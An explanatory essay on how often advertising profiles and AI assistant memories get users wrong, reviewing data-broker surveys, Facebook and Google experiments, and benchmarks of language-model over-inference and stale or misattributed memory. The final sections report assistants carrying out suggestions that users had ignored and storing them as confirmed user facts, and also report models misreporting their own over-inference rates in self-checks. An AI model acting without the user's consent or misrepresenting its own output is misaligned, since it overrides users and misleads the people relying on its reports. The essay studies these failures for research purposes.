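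The 183 American volunteers judged 1,432 broker labels, or about eight each. They called around 40% of the labels "not at all accurate", and 56% of those about investments. In Pew's survey, only 6% of the people who had a list chose that answer, but they were rating the whole list, and a few accurate entries can keep a list from getting the lowest rating.

The share of wrong labels varied widely between volunteers, and many profiles were neither largely correct nor largely false. This suggests that brokers make mistakes even about people they have correctly identified. If linking accounts to the wrong person were the only problem, most profiles would be either largely correct or largely false.

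For *What do they know about me?* (2015), Rao, Schaub and Sadeh interviewed eight graduate students about their profiles from BlueKai, Google or Yahoo, and all eight found errors. One student's BlueKai profile had about 570 entries, including some 300 purchases of ordinary goods from shops. Another profile repeatedly described its owner as rich, with an income above $350,000, credit in the top 1% and an American Express card, none of which was true.

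The researchers then surveyed 100 people online and invited them to look at their own profiles. Of the 51 who described what they found, 23 (45%) reported errors, nine had empty profiles and three said their profile was accurate. People chose whether to comment and nobody went through every entry, so the true share of profiles with errors may not be 45%. The figure of "as much as 80% inaccuracy" in the paper's summary comes from one participant's remark about one profile.

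Most of those who found errors or an empty profile were relieved. In the interviews, the student wrongly listed as wealthy wasn't worried until an entry about non-prescription medicine turned out to be correct, and then said, "Now I am scared." Two interviewees said they wouldn't correct mistakes because that would help companies track them, so errors can remain even when users notice them and have a button to fix them.

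### Odd labels and false ones

In June 2023, the news site The Markup published an analysis of a 650,000-row file from the website of Xandr, Microsoft's advertising platform. The privacy researcher Wolfie Christl had found the file, which dated from May 2021. Each row named a segment for sale and the company that supplied it. Some segments are comic, such as "Birkenstocks and Beemers" and heavy buyers of refrigerated meat pies, but advertisers could also choose troubling ones, such as people with a "propensity for" depression, people who feel they "get a raw deal out of life", and "Retiring on Empty - Singles".

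The file is good evidence of what companies were willing to sell, but it names no individuals, so it can't show whether any label was true of anyone. Even a strange label can be accurate, since a supermarket with a loyalty-card program may know exactly who buys a lot of meat pies. Some rows were lists of words that advertisers used to keep their ads away from certain pages, not descriptions of people.

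Showing that a label is false requires comparing it with the person it describes. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, did this after asking the grocery chain Food Lion for his data. The 32-page reply listed his household as "Tough Times", a segment from the data broker Experian. A 2014 Experian document described the group as older, lower-income single people, typically living in inner-city apartments. Bowers is married and said that he and his wife do well financially. He suspected that the label came from the poor neighborhood around his Food Lion. If he was right, the label applied a group average to his household. Experian told The Markup that the segments it had asked about were outdated and no longer on sale.

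The Record reported similar cases among people who work in advertising. One large broker had listed Arielle Garcia, a former privacy chief at an ad agency, as a Southeast Asian single mother of two. She is married, has no children and has no Asian ancestry. Profiles described Joshua Lowcock, president of the media company Quad Media, as a heavy drinker, a smoker and a fan of extreme sports. He said he was none of these. One broker listed him as living in New Jersey instead of Connecticut, and another gave his address as an empty block in New York.

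"Single mother" and "New Jersey resident" are ordinary labels, and both were false of these two people. Their stories show how wrong a profile can be. But Garcia and Lowcock were both critics of the industry, and reporters pick memorable examples, so we can't tell from these stories how often such errors happen.

### When a person's own verdict is good evidence

A user's answer is almost as good as an official record when the label has a clear meaning and concerns a plain fact the user knows, such as whether Garcia has children. The user's answer is weaker evidence for the many labels that are vague, unflattering or about something the user doesn't know.

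People often accept vague descriptions as true of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. Some of the BlueKai entries that Rao and colleagues found seem designed to produce it, such as "Stop and Smell the Roses – Most Likely", which few people would object to. The ChatGPT memory about a user's fear of failure over major career decisions has the same weakness, since most people have felt that fear at some point. Researchers could measure the effect by mixing entries from a stranger's profile into each person's list, but neither Pew nor Bashir and colleagues did so.

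People may also reject a label because they dislike it. Of the Facebook users who thought their list was inaccurate, 78% were uncomfortable with Facebook making it, compared with 48% of those who thought it was accurate. Hitlin and Rainie's survey doesn't show whether the errors made people uncomfortable or people who disliked the list were quicker to call it wrong. Bowers could support his objection to "Tough Times" with facts about his marriage and income. Someone labeled "Easily Deflated", another segment in the Xandr file, would find it harder to disprove the label, and their denial would be weak evidence that it was wrong.

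Users sometimes don't know whether a label is correct. One of Rao and colleagues' interviewees had forgotten about a health condition in his profile that was more than five years old. Many broker labels describe a household rather than a person. A man might reject a label about pregnancy tests that his wife bought with their shared loyalty card, although the label would be true of the household.

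Users can also misread a label. Two people in the online survey thought "High Confidence" or "Medium Confidence" described their personality, when these labels referred to how sure the company was of its data. Even the researchers couldn't tell whether "Credit Card Interest Score" referred to the interest rate someone paid or how much that person wanted a new card.

Predictions are a separate problem because the outcome may not be known yet. BlueKai gave some people a "High Propensity" to buy car insurance online. A person with no such plans might call that wrong and then buy a policy a month later. Even if she never does, a prediction that 70% of a group will buy insurance can still be correct, because it allows for the 30% who won't. To test the label, researchers would have to follow everyone who had it and count how many bought insurance.

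## Experiments on why advertising profiles go wrong

When someone says a label is wrong, we usually can't tell where it came from, because no outsider has a full record of the data the company had. Experiments with invented users avoid this problem. Researchers open a new account or a browser with no history, carry out planned actions and record which labels appear. If an account has done only one thing and a label follows, that action is very probably the cause.

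### Fourteen invented Facebook users

Aafaq Sabir, Evan Lafontaine and Anupam Das of North Carolina State University used this method in *Analyzing the Impact and Accuracy of Facebook Activity on Facebook's Ad-Interest Inference Process* (2022). They created 14 Facebook accounts, controlled each account's activity, and tracked the interests Facebook listed for it. They judged 33.22% of these interests inaccurate or irrelevant, according to NC State's *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target*.

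Scrolling through a page was enough for Facebook to list its subject as an interest. Social Media Today's *So how accurate are Facebook’s ad targeting options anyway?* quotes two more examples. The researchers left a negative comment on a Harry Potter page, and Facebook added Harry Potter and Daniel Radcliffe, the films' lead actor, to the account's interests. When they visited the page of the technology company Apple, Facebook listed an interest in the fruit.

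An invented user has no real interests, so the researchers could only compare the labels with the behavior they had planned. The 33% rate therefore depends on which actions they chose. More hostile comments would probably have raised it.

For the second part of the study, the researchers recruited 146 people from several regions through Mechanical Turk and collected their Facebook interests with a browser extension. Participants said 29.3% of these interests did not interest them. NC State calls this comparable to the earlier rate, but that rate was about whether labels fit a script, not whether people cared about the subjects.

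Marketing Brew's *Facebook’s interest targeting is inaccurate about 30% of the time, study finds* (2022) reported that the labels were right about two-thirds of the time. That figure is probably too high, because many of the labels counted as right may have been of only slight interest. Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues, in *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players* (2024), had 154 people rate their interests from one to five stars. They gave four or five stars to only 38.6% of their Facebook interests and one star to 29.5%, almost the same share as the earlier study found inaccurate.

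The test accounts were new, with no other users and no old activity, so neither can explain the errors. The experiment gives direct evidence that Facebook mistakes actions for interests and confuses things that share a name. The evidence for other causes (shared devices, split identities, old data and payment for reach) comes mostly from patterns in data about real people.

### Actions that don't show an interest

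Facebook used to explain why it had assigned each interest. *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (2018) examined 5.5 million assigned interests and found only six explanations. Five named a specific user action: adding the interest, clicking on an ad, installing an app, liking a page, and commenting or sharing. The sixth, "what you do on Facebook", was vaguer and could include looking at a page, which no explanation specifically mentioned. Sabir and his colleagues found the explanations they saw too general and sometimes misleading.

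Google also seems to add labels after slight contact with a subject. For *Who's Most Targeted and Does My New Adblocker Really Help*, Bertmar, Gerhardsen and colleagues had software browse the web as six invented people for 21 days in spring 2021. One was a divorced 37-year-old history teacher who had children and liked cooking, travel and electronics. The software had 200 search phrases for each person, 80% about interests and the rest about private life. It searched Google, clicked on results and followed links for up to three hours a day. The researchers gave each person a Google account and checked its advertising profile after every session.

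Google listed all of the invented people's interests within four days, but it identified only 10 of the 18 facts about their work, relationships and children. It missed the occupation of three people, the relationship status of three and the parental status of two. The researchers report that the profiles matched 50% to 100% of each person's traits, but those figures include age and gender, which Google can learn when someone creates an account.

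The match scores also do not account for false labels. The largest group of labels in the profiles had no obvious connection to the invented person, and this group changed the most. Bertmar and colleagues suggest that Google reacted quickly to any topic the software came across, including those it rarely revisited.

Reitinger and colleagues looked for the same effect in real browsing. In 46% of changes to participants' Google profiles, at least one new interest matched the broad subject of a page the participant had visited in about the previous ten minutes. The figure was 21% for narrower subjects and a window of about five minutes. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since a broad subject such as shopping fits almost anyone's browsing. Participants may also have used other devices that the researchers couldn't see. Reitinger and colleagues say they can't show that browsing caused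 the changes.

### Why rare labels so often look absurd

Labels based on an action can be mostly wrong even when the action is good evidence of a trait. Suppose 2% of people own a horse. In a given month, 60% of horse owners and 6% of everyone else visit a riding shop's website. The other visitors include parents whose children take lessons and people looking for waterproof boots. An advertising company labels every visitor a "horse owner".

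Out of 10,000 people, 200 own a horse, and 120 of them visit the shop. The other 9,800 don't own one, but 588 of them visit it too. The hit rate is therefore 120 ÷ (120 + 588), or about 17%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any trait and any cue:

hit rate = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, t is the share of people with the trait who show the cue, and f is the share of everyone else who shows it:

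(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.06) = 0.012 ÷ 0.0708 ≈ 17%

The cue is ten times as common among horse owners as among other people, and the label has a lift of 8.5. An advertiser selling saddles would find the label useful, but it is wrong about five people in six because horse owners are so rare. If half of all people owned a horse, the label would be right 91% of the time, with a lift of only 1.8. For a trait that 2% of people have, a cue must be 49 times as common among them as among everyone else for the label to be right half the time.

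A profile can contain hundreds of labels, so these errors add up. Suppose a company checks everyone for 500 traits, each as rare as owning a horse and with equally good cues. The average person has ten of these traits. The company finds six of them and adds about 29 false ones, which may include keeping bees, flying planes and owning a horse.

Real cues vary in quality, so the example shows how absurd profiles can arise but not how common they are. It also helps explain why people remember some errors and not others. A false "sports interested" label is easy to overlook because most people have at least some interest in sport, but it would be hard for Arielle Garcia to miss being listed as a Southeast Asian single mother of two.

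### Several people on one device

In *Validating the Veracity of User Data Collected and Disclosed by Ad Networks*, Tatar (2012) describes one way sharing a device can cause errors. Yahoo's ad settings page used personal details from the account of the last person to sign in on the browser, and Yahoo stated this on the page. If a teenager checked her Yahoo email on the family computer and her father then used it, Yahoo would have had her age and gender on file for his browsing.

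It is hard to know how many errors occur because people share a browser. Data brokers' "male" labels were less accurate in households with children, perhaps because of sharing, but those households may differ in other ways too. Researchers could investigate this by simulating two users who take turns in one browser, then repeating the test with a separate browser for each.

### One person split across many cookies

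Companies can also mistake one person for several. Coey and Bailey (2016), in *People and Cookies*, measured how often people have more than one cookie. They worked at Facebook and used data from Atlas, its service for showing ads on other companies' websites and apps. When people signed in to Facebook, Atlas could tell which cookies belonged to the same person.

In July 2015, just over half of the people had more than one cookie, and over 10% had more than ten. About half of the cookies belonged to people with at least eight. The true numbers are probably higher, since some people never sign in to Facebook on some of their devices.

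This could easily lead to wrong labels. If the woman with the Lisbon flights searches on her laptop but books on her phone, the laptop's profile contains the search but not the booking. A company could keep her in the "travel interested" segment for weeks after she has booked.

Coey and Bailey studied how split records also distort tests of whether ads work. In these tests, a company shows an ad to randomly chosen cookies and compares the spending linked to cookies with and without the ad. A person with several cookies may be in both groups.

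Suppose each extra ad adds an amount β to a person's spending, and the person is equally likely to buy on any of J devices. Only 1/J of the extra spending then happens on the device that showed the ad. The rest happens on the other devices, where the company has no reason to connect it with the ad. On average:

measured effect = β ÷ J

bias = measured effect − true effect = −β × (1 − 1 ÷ J)

When a person uses three devices, the company measures only a third of the true effect. Coey and Bailey simulated two ad campaigns using the real distribution of cookies, and the tests measured 30.4% of the true effect, which matches the formula for an average of about 3.3 cookies per person.

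The formula assumes that ads are spread evenly and independently across devices, and that the ads people see don't affect which device they buy on. Lin and Misra (2020), in *The Identity Fragmentation Bias*, showed that when these conditions don't hold, the error can go in either direction. In their example, one customer sees two ads and another sees four, but each makes one purchase, so the extra ads have no effect. They then split each customer into a phone record and a computer record. If both customers buy on the device where they saw more ads, each ad appears to add 0.4 purchases. If they buy on the other device, each ad appears to prevent 0.4 purchases.

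Lin and Misra divide the bias into three parts:

bias = ϑ × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)

The factor ϑ is always positive when the model has only one kind of ad. Δ₁ comes from splitting a person's purchases between records, and it pulls the estimate toward zero. Δ₂ comes from splitting the ads the person saw, and its direction depends on whether people who see many ads on one device also see many on another. Δ₃ comes from a false link between ads and purchases, for instance when someone does almost everything on a phone and so sees ads and shops there.

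In data from an online retailer, the third part was the largest. The researchers split each of 391,195 customer records into phone, computer and tablet records. The estimated effect of search ads on visits to the retailer's site rose by 40%, and that of display ads by 88%. The simple formula would have predicted a fall of two-thirds. The exact percentages are uncertain because a commercial matching company had linked the original records, and such companies make mistakes.

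*What Cookie-Based Advertising Effectiveness Fails to Measure* gives another reason to doubt the simple formula. It analyzed a field experiment with ads aimed at previous visitors to a company's website. People with cookies in both the test and comparison groups were more engaged and spent more than others.

In Lin and Misra's simulations, linking only some of the records often moved estimates further from the truth. These studies show that split records distort what companies learn about groups of customers, but none of them included a test of whether split records also lead to wrong labels for individuals.

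### Broad and ambiguous categories

The test in which Facebook confused Apple with the fruit shows that ambiguous names can cause errors, but a single example can't show how often they do. There is more data on labels that are too broad. *How to measure musical preference on Facebook?* (2020) compared the music labels Facebook gave people with their answers to a survey. Facebook had linked 81% of participants to rock and about a quarter to classical, the least common label. It assigned rock, electronic music and hip-hop to more people than said they liked them, but world music to fewer.

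A label that covers 81% of people can't be very informative, even if it is usually right. Let s be the share of people with the label, h its hit rate and b the base rate. The rock fans who have the label can't outnumber all the rock fans, so:

h × s ≤ b, and therefore lift = h ÷ b ≤ 1 ÷ s = 1 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.23

The label could reach this limit only if every rock fan had it. Any label that covers most of the population has the same problem.

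The study doesn't show why Facebook linked so many people to rock. The category may be too broad, or Facebook may need very little evidence to assign it. According to the study, Facebook's patents suggest that it also uses the interests of people's friends. Someone who never listens to rock could then get the label because her friends do.

### Old data and unstable guesses

Some labels change much faster than people do. Reitinger and colleagues checked their participants' Google profiles 46,457 times, and the number of labels had changed in 4,620 of those checks. The typical participant's profile had 28 such changes in a week. Most of the new labels were interests, but about 70 concerned marital status. Few of the 158 participants can have married or divorced that week. Google also labeled two people female at one time and male at another.

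Tatar saw similar changes in a controlled test. He visited the same 15 websites once a day for ten days and did much the same things on them, but the age range Google assigned to his browser changed several times. Some interest labels also appeared and disappeared. "Autos & Vehicles" was often missing from the settings page, although Google kept showing car ads.

These changes are a sign of unstable guesses, not old data. Frequent updates may protect against old data, because Google removes labels as well as adding them. Old information is probably a bigger problem in brokers' files, such as the BlueKai profile that listed a health condition more than five years old, but one case can't show how common the problem is. To measure it, researchers could simulate an interest on a test account for a month, then stop and count the days until the label disappears.

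### Payment for reach

A company that sells ads can earn more from a larger segment, even if the extra people don't belong in it. Suppose the company with the "horse owner" label also gives it to anyone who scrolls past a picture of a horse. The looser rule might cover 90% of horse owners and 30% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, the segment would grow from 708 to 3,120, while its hit rate would fall from 17% to under 6%. The company could show ads to more than four times as many people, and the advertiser would reach 180 horse owners instead of 120.

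Caravaca and colleagues argue that the big platforms assign far too many interests. The table gives the number of interests each platform had assigned to a typical participant, and the share of those interests that participants rated four or five stars. The last row is for a simple alternative that the researchers built, a list of the 25 most common topics of the websites a person visited in the previous two months.

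| Source of labels | Median number of interests | Rated four or five stars |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 317 | 38.6% |
| Twitter | 230 | 36.7% |
| LinkedIn | 67 | 42.0% |
| Google | 43 | 40.1% |
| Topics of visited websites | 25 | 46.7% |

The simple list did best, but its topics were broader than many of the platforms' interests. Broad topics appeal to more people, so they would get higher ratings even if the method were no better. The number of interests assigned seems to matter little, because Facebook assigned seven times as many as Google but had almost the same share of high ratings.

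Caravaca and colleagues found better evidence in the ads that participants received, which tended to use the more relevant interests. They conclude that the platforms can tell which interests fit a person but hide this from users and advertisers. If so, the platforms could remove many of the poor labels but choose not to.

Another possible explanation is that advertisers, who choose which interests to target, prefer popular ones that fit more people. Outside researchers can't test whether being paid for reach causes a platform's errors, because they would have to change how the platform earns its money and see whether its labels improved.

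## What assistants wrongly conclude about invented users

Researchers also test AI assistants with invented users, but they usually invent more details about each user than the Facebook study did, including a job, a home, habits and tastes. They show the assistant part of this description and hide the rest. They can then score each of the assistant's conclusions on whether the visible part supports it and whether the hidden part shows it to be true.

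Both checks are hard with real users, who may forget what they typed six months ago or misjudge a description of themselves, as with advertising profiles. Invented users avoid these problems, but their conversations, often written by a language model, are tidier than real ones. Tests with invented users are therefore good evidence of which mistakes assistants make, but weaker evidence of how often they make them in real accounts.

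### Three facts and six requests

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) presents MirageBench, a test built around 150 invented people. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, diet and living situation, but the assistant gets only three facts about the person. One invented person is Alex Chen, who works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee this morning.

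The researchers gave these facts to 12 language models and told them to be "specific and personalized". They then asked each model, on the user's behalf, for a dating profile, a weekend itinerary for an unfamiliar city, a letter of recommendation, an idea for a $100 birthday gift, a description of the user's home, and a guess at what stresses the user most. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, found 143,616 claims about the users in the replies and put each into one of four categories.

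| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a revealed fact | Alex enjoys rock climbing |
| Reasonable | Adds one step of common sense | Someone who was watching anime at 4 a.m. may be a night owl |
| Stereotype | Applies an idea about a group | A software engineer's home has a modern, functional design |
| Fabricated | Has no support | Alex wants a partner who shares a passion for adventure |

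Sun and colleagues count the last two categories as over-inference:

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) ÷ all claims about the user

The rate ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The average was 41.6%, made up of 31.1 points for fabricated claims and 10.5 for stereotypes. About a quarter of the claims restated something the user had revealed.

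To check the judge, a person classified 400 of the claims without seeing its decisions. The two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference, so the judge seems to have applied the definition consistently. Small differences between models may still not be meaningful, especially because the judge comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate.

Stereotypes affected the results. The rate was 44.8% for the third of personas that fit common expectations and 37.0% for another third that defied them, which included a male kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds. The models never saw the hidden profiles, so the difference probably came from the three revealed facts. Few people have a stereotype of a weightlifter who knits, so a model has less to base its guesses on.

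### What the 42% includes

The rate depended heavily on the request.

| Request | Claims | Over-inference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Describe my home | 31,238 | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 26,885 | 48.2% |
| Guess what stresses me most | 20,085 | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 25,971 | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 20,052 | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 19,385 | 27.0% |

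A job, a climbing trip and a cat are not enough to describe Alex's home. The request was for what the model *thinks* the home looks like, so a user would expect a guess. A convincing letter of recommendation also needs achievements, and the three facts include none. These two requests produced 40% of all the claims. Without them, the overall rate falls from 41.8% to about 34%, which is still a third of the claims about users.

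Some of the remaining over-inferences are things the user had practically just told the assistant. Someone who asks for a weekend itinerary is presumably planning a weekend trip. But the judge was instructed not to treat the request as evidence, so it counted "The user is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated. Sun and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a real system has no special access to a user's intentions, though they accept that the rule makes the rate an upper bound for such tasks. Their defense is weak because a request is also something the user said.

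True guesses count as over-inferences too. Alex's hidden profile includes the word "introverted". If a model called Alex introverted because many people imagine programmers that way, it would be right, but the judge would still mark the claim as a stereotype. The 42% therefore measures unsupported claims, whether or not they are true, and can't be compared with the hit rates of data brokers. The judge also recorded whether each claim was true, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many were false.

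These claims appeared in the assistants' replies, and the test did not include the companies' own memory systems. If an assistant invents a houseplant when describing Alex's home, the mistake does little harm unless the assistant saves it and later recommends plant food.

### The same models, asked directly

The researchers also asked the models to list everything they could reasonably infer from the three facts and to mark each item as stated or inferred. This time the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect.

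Sun and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize unsupported claims but produce them anyway when writing for the user. That may be right, but the two requests were very different. Asking for a list of reasonable inferences encourages caution, and the list can include the three given facts, which are always correct. The paper also doesn't make clear whether "incorrect" means the same as over-inference. The comparison does show that a model's over-inference rate isn't fixed. A memory note seems more like an item on a list than a line in a dating profile, so the rate for stored notes could be much lower than 42%.

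Having a model check its own work may not reliably reduce the problem. After each reply, the models sorted their own claims into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inferences, while the judge classed 48.7% that way. Kimi-K2.5 classed 58.2% of its claims as over-inferences, compared with the judge's 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it by the judge's count (a correlation of −0.60), although with so few models this could be chance.

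Self-checks were more useful for comparing replies by the same model. Given one reply with a high over-inference rate and one with a low rate, a model's own check would pick the worse one 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How guesses pile up

A small pilot tested what happens when a model keeps its guesses. Two invented users each sent eight messages, and after each message the model updated a structured memory. GPT-5.5 had an average of 18.5 inferred attributes in memory after the first round and 125 after the eighth:

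(125 − 18.5) ÷ 7 ≈ 15.2 more attributes per round

Three other models passed 100 entries. At the other extreme, GPT-5.4-nano ended with 15, about as many as it started with, because it dropped or replaced most of its entries every round.

Some of this growth is due to the instructions, which required the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Each message also contained new evidence. The researchers counted the inferred attributes but did not report how many were unsupported, so a memory with 125 entries could be mostly sensible.

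More worryingly, Sun and colleagues found no case in which any model retracted a guess because a later message contradicted it. In the second round, GPT-5.5 recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". In the seventh, the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time, but the entry stayed. The pilot had only two users, so it can't show how common such failures are.

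### Stereotypes that persist after users say who they are

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether users can prevent wrong guesses by stating the facts at the start. They used templates to create 14,000 short conversations with three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In some conversations, the user began by stating an age, gender, race or social class, then asked six questions about things that people associate with a different group. For example, a user who said he was a man might ask for advice on clothing design.

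To see what the models had concluded, the researchers inserted the words "I think the gender of this user is" at several points. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the user's group from the numbers a model computes internally. For Llama, the probe found the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations with conflicting stereotypes. Gemma was affected more widely. For white users, non-binary users, and users who asked about stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe found the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in 24% to 39%.

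The models' answers changed less. When the researchers asked "What is my gender?", the models seldom named the stereotyped gender. The effect was clearer when gender was relevant to a request but not its subject, as in requests for advice. Gemma's mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points. In another case, a user who hadn't stated a race asked several questions on stereotypically Asian subjects, then asked for a story about a festival "from my culture". Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

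A probe can misread a model, or detect information that the model never uses. In neutral conversations with users who hadn't given their age, the probe tended to classify Llama's and Gemma's users as children. But when users stated their group and then discussed neutral subjects, the probe was right more than 90% of the time for Llama. Probe errors therefore probably don't explain most of Llama's wrong conclusions about users' gender.

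The researchers could largely undo the effect by adjusting the models' internal numbers toward the stated group. When the user hadn't stated a group, adjusting them toward "no information" made the models' indirect answers mention the stereotyped group even more often. These models are much smaller than those in current assistants. If larger models behave similarly, a correct entry in assistant memory, such as "the user is a man", won't always stop a reply from treating him as a woman.

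### Facts that are no longer true

In MirageBench, the models never had enough evidence, but an assistant can also have enough and fail to connect an old fact with a new one. Suppose a user says he cycles to work every day, then mentions months later that he has broken his leg. He never says he has stopped cycling, but an assistant that then plans his commute should realize he can't ride a bike.

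In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) created 400 scenarios like this one and buried the two statements in long chat histories. They asked three questions about each scenario. The first was a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second was based on the outdated fact, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third was an ordinary request for a commuting plan, with no mention of the bike or the leg.

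Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing systems, with 55.2% of answers correct. Its results depended heavily on the wording. The middle column covers changes to the same fact, such as a user who lived in Seattle and later sets up utilities in Portland. The right-hand column covers changes that affect another fact, as the broken leg does.

| Question | Same fact changed | Related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
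| Is the old fact still true? | 92% | 69% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% |

Other systems did much worse. GPT-5.4 got 15.7% right. Five existing memory programs scored between 5.1% and 17.8%, although all ran on GPT-4o mini, an old model that scored 8.7% by itself. With the same model, the researchers' own prototype reached 68.0% by checking which stored facts each new message might affect. Most of the prototype's advantage over Gemini came from rejecting false assumptions, and it did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests.

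When a new statement arrived, LightMem, the most accurate of the five memory programs, found the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but it judged that only 3.3% of those entries needed an update. When it left an outdated entry unchanged, both the old and new facts stayed in memory.

Some of the scenarios themselves require a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. In one, a user says they have got used to the pace of life in Portland, and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after relentless dry heat. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a holiday in Arizona would explain the scorpion just as well. A system that never went beyond the evidence would do well on MirageBench but fail this question. The questions with false assumptions are also debatable, because someone who says he cycles every day may have recovered. Assistants may score low on them partly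 because they accept the latest thing the user said.

*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) examined the block of stored facts that memory software adds to a request before the language model responds. The study's invented histories included details such as meeting times, most of which changed at least once. When the software stored new values without retiring old ones, 70.3% of the blocks contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one. None of the 1,200 blocks did when the software correctly recognized each new value as an update and kept only the latest.

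The hard part is recognizing that a new statement updates an old one. LongMemEval is a public set of chat histories in which users mention a fact and later change it. Of several methods tested on 32 of its questions, none matched the old and new statements in more than two cases.

Trying harder to find updates can lead a system to remove facts that are still true. In the invented histories, four language models missed fewer updates than a simple rule did, but they sometimes filed a new fact under the wrong heading, which removed a correct one. Only 56% to 64% of their blocks contained the current value and no wrong ones, compared with 78% for the simple rule.

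An outdated value doesn't always reach the user. In a smaller test, 154 blocks contained one, and one small language model repeated it in 45 of its replies and another in 67.

### Facts about someone else

The same study looked at confusion between people with the same first name. Suppose a user knows two people called Maria and starts typing "the meeting with Maria is at". Even with every fact up to date, 12.1% of the blocks contained a detail about the wrong person. That average hides how bad the problem was where it could occur. Only 223 of the 1,200 requests involved a shared name, and 145 of them produced the error:

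145 ÷ 1,200 = 12.1% of all requests

145 ÷ 223 = 65% of requests with a shared name

In 94 of the 145 cases, the right person's detail came first and the wrong person's appeared further down. A language model might still choose correctly, but it would have to identify which Maria the user meant.

Deng and Sinchaisri also put ten conversations from LoCoMo, a public collection of long conversations, into one memory. When a question concerned a speaker who shared a first name with another speaker, 54.3% of the blocks included something from the other person's conversation. This is a harsh test, since an assistant shouldn't normally mix the conversations of unrelated people. A family sharing one account would come closer to this situation.

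A strict filter that kept only facts about the person the user was writing to eliminated the errors in the invented histories, but it found only 2% of the relevant facts when the user wanted to know about somebody else. A more flexible rule, which also used the connections between people, cut the error rate from 12.1% to 3.2% without this loss. It couldn't help with the LoCoMo conversations, where the memory listed two different men as "john".

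An assistant may also use one person's details to answer a question about someone it knows nothing about. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this by storing a description of Yuki Tanaka, who can't eat shellfish, and asking whether Noah Brooks eats it. The right answer is that the assistant has no information about him. In such tests, the language model sometimes said it didn't remember the person but still answered from someone else's habits.

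In both studies, the facts already have the right person's name attached, and the confusion happens later, when the assistant retrieves or uses them. Neither study covers the mistake in which the assistant records a mother's bad knee as belonging to her daughter, the woman who asked for a gentler Lisbon itinerary. To measure that mistake, researchers would need to invent users who often talk about their relatives and check whose name the assistant puts on each new memory.

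### Conditions that get lost

Memory software shortens what users say, and the shorter version can be too broad. Garg and colleagues give the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" becoming "allergic to peanuts", which leaves out how dangerous the allergy is. Their tests include many facts that hold only under a certain condition. One invented character, Captain Aurelio, recites a naval proverb only when someone offers him black tea. The software stored his habit but not the exact condition. When the researchers asked whether he would recite the proverb after someone offered him biscuits but no drink, the model answered "Maybe".

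The captain does recite the proverb, but the stored version overgeneralizes by suggesting that he might do it at any time. For a real user, "doesn't drink coffee after 3 p.m." could become "doesn't drink coffee", and the assistant might then leave cafés out of a morning itinerary.

The stored entry contains nothing untrue, so the mistake is hard to find without comparing the entry with the original conversation. Using a stronger language model inside the memory software generally didn't help in these tests, and sometimes made results worse, because the stronger models could write long notes that got in the way of the useful details.

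### Suggestions that the user never accepted

Some entries come from the assistant's own suggestions. For example, the assistant might offer to decline all future sales pitches without asking, and the user might change the subject. If the assistant later declines a pitch without asking, it has treated its suggestion as the user's instruction.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built 160 scenarios of this kind and tested five versions of each. In one version the user accepts the suggestion, and in another the user ignores it. Weeks later in the invented history, the same situation comes up. The assistant should act if the user accepted and ask if the user didn't, and it gets credit only for doing both:

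score = pairs with both decisions right ÷ all pairs

Across four language models and six memory setups, the scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.23. The setup that gave the model the whole conversation history scored no higher than 0.14. When the user had accepted a suggestion only for certain situations, the assistants were also poor at keeping to that limit, scoring from 0.00 to 0.43.

An assistant that always asks and one that never asks would both score zero, so these scores don't show how often assistants act without permission. Chen and colleagues measured that separately and found that a Qwen model using the memory program Mem0 carried out 26% of the suggestions that users had ignored. When they also gave the model the content of the assistant's earlier suggestions, the share rose to 53%, because nothing in that content showed whether the user had agreed.

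The way agents store suggestions explains part of the problem. The researchers examined two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which can carry out tasks and have their own memories. Of the ignored suggestions that the agents saved, they recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. A user reading such a memory would find what looked like her own instruction, and without a record of its source, she couldn't tell that the assistant had come up with it.

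A DeepSeek model that reasoned before answering scored 0.73 when given labels showing whether the user had accepted each suggestion, compared with 0.07 when given the suggestions alone and 0.16 when given the full conversation. The model could evidently use this information but seldom inferred it from the dialogue.

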